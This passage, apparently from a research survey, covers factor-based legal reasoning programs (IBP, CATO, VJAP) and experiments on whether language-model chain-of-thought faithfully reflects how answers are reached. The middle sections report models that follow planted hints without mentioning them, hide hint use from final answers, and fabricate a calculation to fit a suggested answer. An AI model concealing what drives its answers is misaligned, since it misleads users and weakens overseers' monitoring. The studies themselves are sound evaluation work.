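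In the variant, precedent A still resolves the issue of secrecy efforts in Arden's favour. When CATO compared whole cases, the chief chemist's talk (F27) was a ground for distinguishing A, but IBP assigns F27 to the issue of value. Arden has nothing to counter it on that issue, so it loses on value and therefore loses the case. In CATO, both sides could argue about whether a public talk resembles the reverse-engineerable information in A, but IBP does not address that question.

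The outcome of the new case is the same whichever factors count as weak, because any issue left with only weak factors would default to Arden. The outcome of the variant depends only on the strength of F27. If F27 were weak, the issue of value would not be raised and Arden would win. But the open-source version lists F27 as one of its two knock-out factors, along with F19 (no security measures), so the defendant still wins.

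Without precedent A, IBP would abstain on the issue of secrecy efforts and on the whole case. It would find no precedent with F4, F6 and F10. After dropping F4, it would find B, which the defendant won. If it dropped F6 instead, it would find nothing. If the plaintiff had won B, the same search would have decided the issue for Arden.

### How accurate it was

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP by leaving out one case at a time and predicting its outcome from the others. Bench-Capon's table of results shows 170 correct predictions, 15 errors and one abstention, for an accuracy of 91.4% over 186 cases, but his text gives 184 cases and 91.8%. The correct number of cases is probably 186, since *Issue-Based Prediction Basics* also gives that figure.

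| Program | Correct, as a share of all cases | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.4% | 1 |
| Naive Bayes | 86.5% | 0 |
| CATO, adapted for prediction | About 78% | 22 |
| Issue tree alone | About 73% | 38 |
| HYPO, adapted for prediction | 68.3% | 50 |

The figures for CATO and the issue tree are approximate because their printed counts don't add up to 186. Naive Bayes is a simple statistical method that treats each factor as separate evidence for an outcome. A program that learned rules from the cases did slightly better than Naive Bayes, at 88%.

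Abstentions account for much of the difference between IBP and the older programs. HYPO was right in 93% of the cases it answered, a little more often than IBP. If its 50 abstentions were settled by coin toss, its overall accuracy would be about 82%. IBP's main advantage was therefore that it answered nearly every case with few mistakes. It needed the issue tree as well as precedents to settle the conflicts, and either one alone did worse.

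IBP beat the rule learner by only about six cases. This is weak evidence that it predicts better than statistical methods, but matching them while also giving legal reasons would have been a good result. IBP also relied on factors that human analysts had assigned. Bench-Capon reports that accuracy was much closer to 70% when a companion program, SMILE, extracted the factors from case summaries.

Other researchers have had difficulty building on the result because they never had access to most of the case analyses. Several later programs scored above 90%, but they were tested on only 32 cases, so each case changes the score by about three percentage points.

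The method also needs a suitable area of law. *Issue-Based Prediction Basics* recommends fairly settled questions that courts often decide using the same factors, such as whether someone is an employee or a contractor. With the guide's demonstration database of just 28 cases, the method achieves similar accuracy but leaves more cases undecided.

### Why the trace is faithful

A trace of IBP's steps, such as Arden's column in the table above, is causally faithful by construction, because the steps it lists are the computation that produced the verdict. If the trace lists precedent A as the reason Arden won on secrecy efforts, then IBP retrieved A, checked which side won it and used that result.

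A reviewer can still learn a lot by editing the case and running IBP again.

| Change to the new case | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Remove F4 (nondisclosure agreement) | A and B both match on secrecy efforts, and F27 explains B away; misappropriation is unraised | Plaintiff |
| Remove F15 (unique product) | Value is unraised | Plaintiff |
| Add F27 (public disclosure) | F15 and F27 conflict on value; after dropping F15, IBP finds only B | Abstain |
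| Remove F15 and add F27 | F27 is unopposed on value | Defendant |

Removing the nondisclosure agreement doesn't change the verdict, even though the agreement appears twice in the original trace. If the explanation had come from a language model, this result would cast doubt on whether the agreement mattered. But a reviewer can compare the two IBP traces and see that the agreement settled the confidential relationship issue in the first run and a default settled it in the second.

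The edit also reveals a legally questionable default. Without the agreement, nothing in the file shows that Brock did anything wrong, yet Arden still wins because misappropriation defaults to the plaintiff. In Bench-Capon's 2021 account, however, the plaintiff must prove misappropriation. The default makes sense if silence means that the defendant didn't contest the point, but much less sense if it means that the analyst found no evidence.

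Which factors belong to which issue is also open to dispute. Bench-Capon found that under IBP's tree, a plaintiff with good security measures had no answer on value if its product could be reverse-engineered, so he added F6 (security measures) to the factors that support value. His revised tree also moves F27 from value to secrecy efforts. In this variant, Arden would win on value and lose on secrecy efforts, the reverse of what happens in IBP. Both programs would find for Brock and both traces would be faithful, but the traces would contain opposite reasons for Arden's loss.

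A faithful trace can also start from the wrong factors, or leave out the point the parties care about. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Explaining Factor Ascription*, discuss *Arco v. Chemcast*, a dispute about a grommet. An analyst would record that Arco had disclosed its information, that competitors knew it and that they could reverse-engineer it. All three factors favour the defendant, so the outcome is easy to explain. But Arco had argued that a patent covered its information, which Mumford and colleagues treat as a claim that its product was unique and that Chemcast's was identical. The court rejected this because Chemcast's grommet lacked a recess described in the patent. IBP's trace would not include the recess, because the analyst would have dealt with it before the program started.

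Mumford and colleagues suggest letting users ask why a factor is present or absent. They also point out that a legal explanation must show the losing side that the decision applies the law properly, and must withstand an appeal, but need not describe how anyone reached the decision. By that standard, IBP's faithfulness helps in auditing the program but does little to justify its verdict.

### Explanations organised by issue

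A complete trace includes many steps that nobody disputes. Bench-Capon proposes starting with the contested issues and giving the rest only on request. His format follows a method widely taught in American law schools, in which the writer states the issue, the governing rule, how the rule applies and the conclusion.

For the new case, the issue would be whether Arden made enough effort to keep its method secret, given that it told two customers. The rule, from precedent A, is that a nondisclosure agreement and security measures outweigh disclosure to outsiders. All three factors are in the file, so the rule applies and Arden did make enough effort. If a reader asks "So?", the answer is that the method was a trade secret. If the reader then asks "Why?", the answer includes the method's value, which Brock did not contest and which the unique product supports.

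Bench-Capon's example is *Boeing v. Sierracin*, a dispute over the design of cockpit windows. Boeing had shown its drawings to outsiders but had restricted how they could use them. It had also disclosed information to Sierracin in negotiations, but Sierracin knew it was confidential. The explanation consists of these two conflicts and a precedent that settles each.

This selectiveness can leave out too much. Bench-Capon picks the lowest points in the tree at which factors for both sides meet. In the variant, the only such point on IBP's tree is secrecy efforts, which Arden won. Explaining why Arden lost the case would also require mentioning F27 and value, even though there was no opposing argument on either.

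Working issue by issue also makes precedents more useful. Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson argued in 2021 that comparing whole cases lets a party escape a precedent by pointing to a difference that is irrelevant to the disputed issue. Suppose a defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, and the plaintiff's product could be reverse-engineered. The plaintiff might cite *Mason*, the Lynchburg Lemonade case, to show that security measures can outweigh the risk of reverse engineering. *Mason* involved a breach of confidence rather than a bribe, but that difference doesn't affect whether the information was valuable.

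Dividing a case into issues also reduces the number of factor combinations that precedents must cover. CATO's 26 factors allow about 67 million combinations. In Bench-Capon's revised tree, each point depends on at most five factors or sub-issues, so it has at most 32 combinations. He estimates that fewer than 150 precedents could settle the whole tree, if they were the right ones and courts had decided them consistently.

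Explanations that go straight from factors to issues may leave out the question the court was deciding. In *Mason*, the plaintiff's security measures outweighed the possibility of reverse engineering. In *MBL v. Diekman*, similar measures were not enough because competitors already knew the information. Bench-Capon argues that both courts had to decide whether the protection was sufficient given how available the information was. He would include that question in the explanation but use the original factors to constrain later cases. A program that had learned only that "protection outweighs availability" from *Mason* would have decided *MBL* wrongly.

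### Adding values

IBP can report that one set of factors beat another in a precedent, but it cannot explain why. *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair, 2016) addressed this with a program called VJAP, which links factors to the purposes of trade secret law. Its four values are protecting property, protecting confidentiality, protecting fair competition and keeping public information usable. In the variant, such a program could argue that the public talk weakened Arden's claim to property and strengthened everyone else's claim to use what they had heard.

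VJAP builds a graph of arguments for and against each issue, drawing on how precedents traded one value against another. It can weigh factors within a single issue or across several, whereas in IBP a strong showing on one issue cannot make up for losing another that the plaintiff needs. Each effect of a fact on a value has a numerical weight. VJAP uses these weights to calculate its confidence in each argument, passes the results up the graph to predict a winner, and writes out the arguments as text.

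Grabmair found the predictions promising compared with machine-learning methods, but said the case base was too small for a statistically rigorous assessment. VJAP is also harder to audit than IBP because its weights come from an automatic search for values that fit past cases. A reviewer who doubts how much weight VJAP gave to the public talk has no single precedent to look up.

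## What experiments show about chain-of-thought faithfulness

IBP's trace is known to be faithful because it lists the steps that produced the verdict. A language model's chain-of-thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so researchers test its faithfulness by changing part of the question or the reasoning and checking how this affects the answer.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model finds for Arden, and then someone adds a line to the file saying that a retired judge thinks Brock should win. The model now finds for Brock and explains that two customers had learned part of the method (F10). Nothing else in the file has changed, so the line probably affected the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it.

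Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed reasons for their wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

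In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain-of-thought before answering. They added hints to exam questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three others put the option in a data tag, described it as the answer the grading program would mark correct, or presented it as a leaked answer. The sixth moved the wrong option to the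 top of the list.

Across 41,832 runs, the five hints that added text changed the answer to the hinted option 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged the hint.

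The models disclosed the leaked answer most often (79.4%), the professor's opinion less often (53.9%), and their own supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%). This is unfortunate for legal uses, because a real case file is much more likely to contain a senior colleague's opinion or an earlier draft decision than a leaked answer.

Which text a reviewer reads also matters. A reasoning model writes a chain-of-thought and then a separate answer, and many users see only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer.

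| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The search probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because its keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long chain-of-thought than in a short answer. But chance can hardly explain the results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, where keywords appeared in 93% of the chains-of-thought and in none of the 819 answers. If the parties in the Arden case received only the model's final answer, they might learn nothing about the retired judge, even if much of the chain-of-thought was about him.

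Hint tests can detect only the influences that researchers think to plant. A model that mentions every planted hint could still favour whichever company the file names first without saying so.

### Unfaithful or incomplete?

An explanation can't include everything that affected an answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests therefore wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They first ran a hint test on three small models and got the usual poor result, with at least 80% of hint-driven answers not mentioning the hint. They then examined those answers in other ways.

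Replacing the written reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

They also had each model answer the same question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was a data tag or a visual mark, extra attempts hardly raised the chance. A reviewer usually has only one explanation, so a mention that might have appeared in another attempt is of little use.

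Their most informative experiment separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading question x and reasoning c. Let x′ be the question with the hint added, and c′ the reasoning the model writes when it sees x′. Then, averaged over many questions:

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

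The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning, and the indirect effect by inserting the new reasoning while keeping the hint out of the question. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

In the Arden case, the line about the retired judge might lead the model to write more about the disclosure to customers, and those sentences might then lead it to find for Brock. The disclosure would be a real cause of the answer, but Arden's lawyers would still want to know that the line about the judge had influenced it. Under the definition Matton and colleagues use, an explanation that leaves out an influential concept is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but argue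 that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

A model's written reasoning can also be made up, not just incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4. When the researchers traced its internal computation, they found that it had worked backwards from 4 and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce that answer.

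Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will respond to hint tests by training models to mention planted hints rather than to report what affects their answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose the broader goal of training models to behave consistently with how they describe their behaviour.

### Damaging the reasoning

Researchers can also edit the chain-of-thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a model of 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on eight multiple-choice tasks, collecting 100 chains-of-thought for each question.

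One question said that 30% of an imaginary people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied these and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. On this question, the answer depended on the written steps.

In another test, they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. The table gives results for six of the tasks. A score of 0 would mean the edits never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the model relied more on the text.

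| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score, text cut short | Score, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Civil service logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
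| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On school science questions, the model nearly always gave the answer it would have given without any reasoning. On algebra questions, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On logic questions, writing out the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. Written reasoning can therefore change a decision without improving it, and this could easily happen with legal arguments too.

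Lanham and colleagues also found that the 175-billion-parameter model relied on its written reasoning less than a 13-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tasks. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, models relied on their written reasoning less when the models were larger or the problems were easier. This suggests that a model stops depending on its written reasoning once it can do the task without it.

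If the answer stays the same after these edits, that doesn't prove the reasoning was unfaithful. Deleting half of IBP's printed trace wouldn't change its verdict, even though the trace is faithful. A language model might likewise weigh the nondisclosure agreement internally and then report this correctly in text that doesn't affect its answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent way to determine how the model reasons.

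The format of the reasoning also affects how much a model relies on it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compares ordinary chain-of-thought with methods that split a question into subquestions. Corrupting the reasoning changed the model's answer least often with ordinary chain-of-thought and most often with one of the subquestion methods. IBP's issues are also subquestions, so this gives some reason to hope that a model would rely more on reasoning organised by issue.

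### Task difficulty

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) studied difficulty on a larger scale. Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model reached a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy in brackets.

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Exams (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
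|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, a bad step led to a wrong answer more often on harder tasks. Test format doesn't fully explain this pattern, because Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts within the exam questions, which all have four options. Changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases in school maths but 64.5% in long arithmetic problems. Such edits had much less effect on hard counting and logic problems, probably because the changed number often had little to do with the solution.

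The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people checked a sample of 35 cases from that benchmark in which the software had recorded a wrong answer, and they decided that the model had in fact ignored the bad step in 40% of them. In a random sample, they estimated 24% for hard reasoning, 15% for exams and 0% for school maths, so the order stayed the same.

Jia and Mu point out that the reasoning a monitor reads may have little to do with the model's answer on easy tasks. The reasoning does matter on hard tasks, but the model is also more likely to follow a mistake to the end before anyone can step in.

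### Judged and actual importance

A reviewer who reads a long chain-of-thought has to decide which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can do this, working mainly with maths problems and small Qwen3 models.

At each step of a solution, they had the model write 50 new continuations from that point and counted how many ended in its original final answer. If V(s) is the probability of reaching that answer from the text s, the importance of the next step a is:

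A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote a similar sentence questioning whether it had made a mistake. The first had no effect, while the second led it to find a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

In the main test set, only 1.8% of steps were consequential, and language models were poor at finding them from the text. The best untrained judge reached about a ninth of the maximum score that sampling error allowed. Models trained for the task did better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55–60% were consequential in those solutions, compared with only 8–16% in solutions that ended in the right answer. The judges were all language models, so people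 might do better or worse, but these results give little reason to trust a reader's impression of which step decided the outcome.

Du and colleagues combined this measure with a hint test on 100 everyday moral disputes. In each, an online community strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong, and the hint suggested the opposite. Without the hint, the model gave the suggested answer 37% of the time, and 58% of its responses had at least one consequential step. With the hint, it gave that answer 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses had such a step, so the hint usually determined the answer before the model wrote anything.

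A step can also be essential and still score close to zero. In the new case, the decision might depend on a sentence noting that Brock signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4). But if the model would write some version of that sentence in nearly every continuation, including it at one particular point hardly changes the probability of finding for Arden. The measure can therefore identify steps that shift the likely outcome, but not which premises the answer needed.

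### What written reasoning can still tell a reader

Du and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 with more encouraging results, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, those results have to appear in the text, where a reader can examine them.

Reasoning models also seem to do better than older ones on hint tests. Young reports that Feng and colleagues found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without such training, although they tried only one kind of hint. But when Jia and Mu damaged the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only reasoning model they tested, was the least likely to follow a bad step. This resistance to errors is useful, though it also means that any one written step constrains the answer less.

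Even flawed reasoning can be informative. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculated one side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, without comment. A careful reader could spot the inconsistency from the text alone and learn that some of the calculation had happened outside it. The researchers consider such reasoning partly useful, but they consider an explanation that hides the influence of a hint actively misleading. They recommend continuing to use chain-of-thought to monitor models and communicate with users, as long as nobody treats it as sufficient evidence of how a model reached its answer.

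### How much depends on the measurement

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in the study by Chen and colleagues and 74.8% of the time in Young's *Lie to Me*. Young suggests that the later hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that the later judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

The choice of judge alone makes a large difference to the measured faithfulness rate. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases, such as a statement that the professor had suggested an answer, gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding three language models to judge the cases that the search missed raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 69.7%.

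| Hint | Phrase search plus three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data tag | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Leaked answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading program | 80.6% | 77.7% |

Most of the disagreement about the professor's opinion is over what counts as acknowledging it. Suppose a model writes that a retired judge favours Brock, says it will decide the case on its merits, and then finds for Brock. The phrase search would count this as faithful because the reasoning mentions the judge. Claude might not, because the model presents the judge's opinion as irrelevant. In 883 cases, only the phrase search and its three judges counted the reasoning as faithful, while only Claude did in 2.

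The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first by one method and seventh by the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young doesn't claim that any of the methods is correct and had no human labels to check them against. Published rates from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable.

Other studies have similar problems. Zaman and Srivastava report that their automated judge was often wrong about whether the reasoning mentioned a hint, although their conclusions held when they kept only cases without any of the hint's words. Jia and Mu tried four sets of instructions for the model that judged whether an unsuccessful edit had been ignored or openly corrected, and the share of ignored edits ranged from 4% to 89%. The share of edits that led to a wrong answer stayed the same, because measuring it required only comparing answers,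 not interpreting the text. This is a strong reason for tests of legal justifications to measure changes in the decision wherever possible.

### Tests on legal tasks

Few researchers have run such tests on legal decisions. Sadhu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four legal tasks, usually with 30 cases per model and task. They told each model to name the legal authority it relied on, then changed the authority while keeping the facts the same.

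In one task, a model read the facts of a human rights case and decided whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life. It then decided whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Six models named the article they were asked about in 80–100% of cases, but changed their verdict when the article changed in only 31–59%. Rewording the question changed the verdict in 14–23% of cases for the five models tested, so the article had some effect beyond wording.

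An unchanged verdict can be correct, since a state can violate both articles or neither. A task about confidentiality agreements allowed a fairer test because the correct answer changed in 12 of its 30 cases when the researchers asked about a different contractual duty. The models changed their answers in 50–67% of those 12 cases.

Ordinary mistakes could explain this apparently poor result, even if the models did not ignore the duty they had named. They scored only 58–77% on the task as a whole. If a model got 70% of such questions right and its errors were independent, it would give different answers to the two questions 58% of the time (49% with both answers right and 9% with both wrong).

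In a third task, the models had to choose the correct summary of a court's holding. Replacing the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" changed their choice at most 22% of the time. But the rest of the passage stayed the same, and a lawyer reading it might have chosen the same summary. The safest conclusion is that a model's naming an authority is very weak evidence that its verdict depended on that authority, especially when the model was instructed to name one.

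In *JPO* (2026), legal experts edited one decisive fact in each of 500 criminal cases. A model trained to predict criminal judgments changed its output as the law required in 83% of them, compared with 43% before training. This suggests that training made the model's decisions more responsive to facts, but it doesn't show that the written reasoning had anything to do with the change in output.

None of these legal experiments measured whether the model needed to write out its reasoning. The new case has only four factors, three for Arden and one for Brock, and precedent A settles the only conflict between them. A capable model might conclude immediately that Arden should win and then write a justification that has no effect on the verdict. The variant is harder because the two precedents support different outcomes and neither is more on point. Deciding from a long file whether Arden's precautions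 were good enough to count as security measures (F6) may be harder still.

The models in the experiments above are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which probably need to write less to handle a problem of this size. It is therefore unclear whether weighing a handful of factors still requires a model to reason in writing. A researcher could test this by asking a model for an immediate verdict in many such cases and comparing it with the verdict the same model gives after written reasoning.

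## How factors are listed and assigned to a case

Weighing the four factors in Arden's case may be easy for a strong model, but first someone has to list the possible factors and decide which of them the file contains. Legal experts did both for HYPO, CATO and IBP, and language models can now attempt either task.

### How experts built the trade secret list

The trade secret factors go back to the Restatement of Torts, the summary of case law that also supplied the links between IBP's issues. *Utilizing Vector Space Models for Identifying Legal Factors from Text* (Falakmasir and Ashley, 2017) quotes a passage from the Restatement that lists six considerations instead of defining a trade secret exactly. They include how widely people outside the business know the information, what the owner did to guard it, and how easily others could properly acquire or duplicate it. F20 (known to competitors),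 F6 (security measures) and F16 (reverse-engineerable) resemble these three considerations.

All six considerations concern whether the information is a secret, not how the defendant got it. Factors such as bribery (F2) and deception (F26) must therefore have come from elsewhere, most likely the cases. Bench-Capon thinks it natural that new factors emerged, since CATO's designers analysed many more cases than HYPO's did.

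Researchers traditionally looked for sentences showing that certain facts had occurred and that the court had reached its decision because of those facts or despite them. Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) describe this method in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* as laborious, since scholars may have to read hundreds of cases for one area of law. Facts that weighed against the court's decision are as useful as those that supported it. The plaintiff in precedent A won even though it had disclosed information to outsiders (F10), and a reader who noted only the winner's strengths would have missed that factor.

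### Lists proposed by language models

Gray and colleagues tested whether language models could produce such a list from court opinions. The legal question, from American criminal law, was whether police had reasonable suspicion of drug trafficking when they detained a driver. Experts had already listed the factors for this question, so the researchers could compare the models' lists with the experts' list. The experiment used 173 opinions and had four steps.

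1. GPT-4 picked out the paragraphs containing the court's analysis and conclusion. In 103 opinions that an attorney had also marked, its selections captured on average 97% of the factors in the attorney's.
2. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 read these paragraphs from 50 opinions, ten at a time, and proposed factors. Their instructions stated the legal issue, defined a factor and gave one example from trade secret law, but said nothing else about drug cases.
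3. A person new to this area of law merged and reworded the proposals, following written guidelines. Language models did the same job separately with the same guidelines.
4. GPT-4o and Llama 3 used each list to label the opinions. Two statistical methods, a random forest and an elastic net, then predicted from the labels whether the court had found reasonable suspicion.

The table shows how well the predictions matched the courts' decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

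| List | Labels by | Random forest | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | Expert | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Experts' | Llama 3 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Experts' | GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Refined by the newcomer | Llama 3 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Refined by the newcomer | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Refined by a model | Llama 3 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Refined by a model | GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The newcomer's list was nearly as useful as the experts' list, but most of the fully automatic lists were much worse. The researchers held back a fifth of the cases for testing, probably about 35, so the smaller differences mean little.

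The lists had problems that these scores don't show. Every list, including the newcomer's, counted the officer's training and experience as a factor. Opinions mention it constantly, but it affects whether a judge believes the officer, and a judge can't count it against the driver. Some lists also included the length of the stop, which is a separate legal question, or a police dog's reaction, which comes after the officer has formed a suspicion. A phrase that often appears near a court's conclusion may help predict the outcome without being a legal reason for it.

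Llama's list also varied in how specific its factors were. "Unusual Behavior" could cover almost anything, while another factor covered only suspicious behaviour in a high-crime neighbourhood. The list had no counterpart for eight of the experts' factors. Overly broad factors are the greater danger when checking justifications. If a trade secret list included "responsible conduct", a model could cite it for Arden, and a reviewer would find that no easier to check than the original explanation.

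A more promising proposal from Llama was that using a disguise could support suspicion, with packages in Christmas wrapping as the example. The researchers traced this to a Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Valdivia*, in which a state trooper had testified that smugglers wrap drugs this way around the holidays. They hadn't known about the passage. They thought disguise might be a new factor or a special case of suspicious luggage, depending on whether other judges had relied on anything similar.

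These models are now well out of date, and stronger ones might not make the mistake of including the officer's training. But an expert still needs to review the list, because the newcomer didn't notice the mistake and it didn't show up in the prediction scores.

### Other areas of law

The experts' list for vehicle stops has 18 factors, such as nervous behaviour, an unusual travel plan or a smell that might mask drugs. All of them are grounds for suspicion, whereas the trade secret list has factors for both sides. A court using the vehicle stop list must therefore decide whether the grounds for suspicion are enough, rather than weigh opposing factors.

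*AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) labels 471 American negligence cases, mostly appeals, using 36 legal concepts. The concepts fall under three main headings: duty of care, breach of duty and contributory negligence (the injured person's own carelessness). These headings are closer to issues than to factors. Three final-year law students labelled the cases under an experienced scholar and met weekly to agree on how to apply the guidelines.

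In *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) had people annotate decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, then used the annotations to train models to ascribe factors. They tested the models at three levels of abstraction. In a related paper, Mumford explains that the court's decisions are easy to obtain but annotated versions are not, so the researchers had to create their own. They worked on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial.

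In some areas, a statute or a court has supplied a list of factors. Gray and colleagues mention copyright fair use, spousal support and the right to a speedy trial. However, lawyers use "factor" more loosely than CATO does. For example, one fair use factor, the effect of the copying on the market for the original work, can help either side. It is closer to one of HYPO's dimensions, and an analyst would have to split it into factors that each favor one side before using it in CATO.

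An area suits this approach best when the law is settled, courts have decided many cases, and similar facts keep coming up. Vehicle stops do well on all three. The same constitutional standard applies throughout the United States, so researchers can combine cases from every state. Negligence has settled law and plenty of cases, but the facts vary widely. Sesodia and colleagues give the examples of a surgeon who doesn't wash their hands and a driver who texts. Only the legal idea of carelessness recurs, and labelling a case with that idea already involves much of the judgement that a reviewer would want to check.

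A language model can apply a definition without seeing hundreds of examples, so it needs fewer labelled cases than older programs did. But a justification that relies on precedents still needs enough of them to cover the combinations of factors that arise.

### Facts that no factor covers

Suppose Arden's two customers later returned their notes and promised not to use what they had learned. A court might well think this made the disclosure less serious. CATO has a factor for restricted disclosures (F12), but Arden imposed no restriction when it spoke to the customers. A model limited to the 26 factors must either ignore the returned notes and the promise or stretch F12 to cover them. Stretching F12 is worse because the justification would then appear to rest on an established factor.

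A safer design would let the model report such facts separately, in plain words, and mark them as outside the list. A reviewer could then ask whether they might change the outcome. If courts rely on the same kind of fact in several cases, experts can add a factor for it. Gray and colleagues report that courts create new factors, though infrequently, and that changes in technology or social values can prompt them.

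Adding a factor also means rereading the old cases. Nobody coding precedent A would have recorded whether customers returned their notes, so a missing label there would not mean that the customers kept them. Until someone checks, a program could wrongly treat the returned notes as a difference between Arden's case and A.

### From SMILE to language models

Factor ascription is the step of deciding, from the text of a case, which of the listed factors are present. According to Santosh and colleagues, people did this by hand for every factor-based system before SMILE. Brüninghaus and Ashley explain in *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases* that the cost of this work was slowing the development of such systems.

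SMILE learned to recognise factors in short case summaries. Its designers tried three ways of representing the text. The simplest used only the words. The second replaced names with roles ("Arden" would become "plaintiff"), and the third also used grammar to pair verbs with their subjects and objects. The results were still poor. Falakmasir and Ashley give an average score of 0.21 out of 1, which combines precision (the share of the factors SMILE assigned that were correct) with recall (the share of the correct factors that it found).

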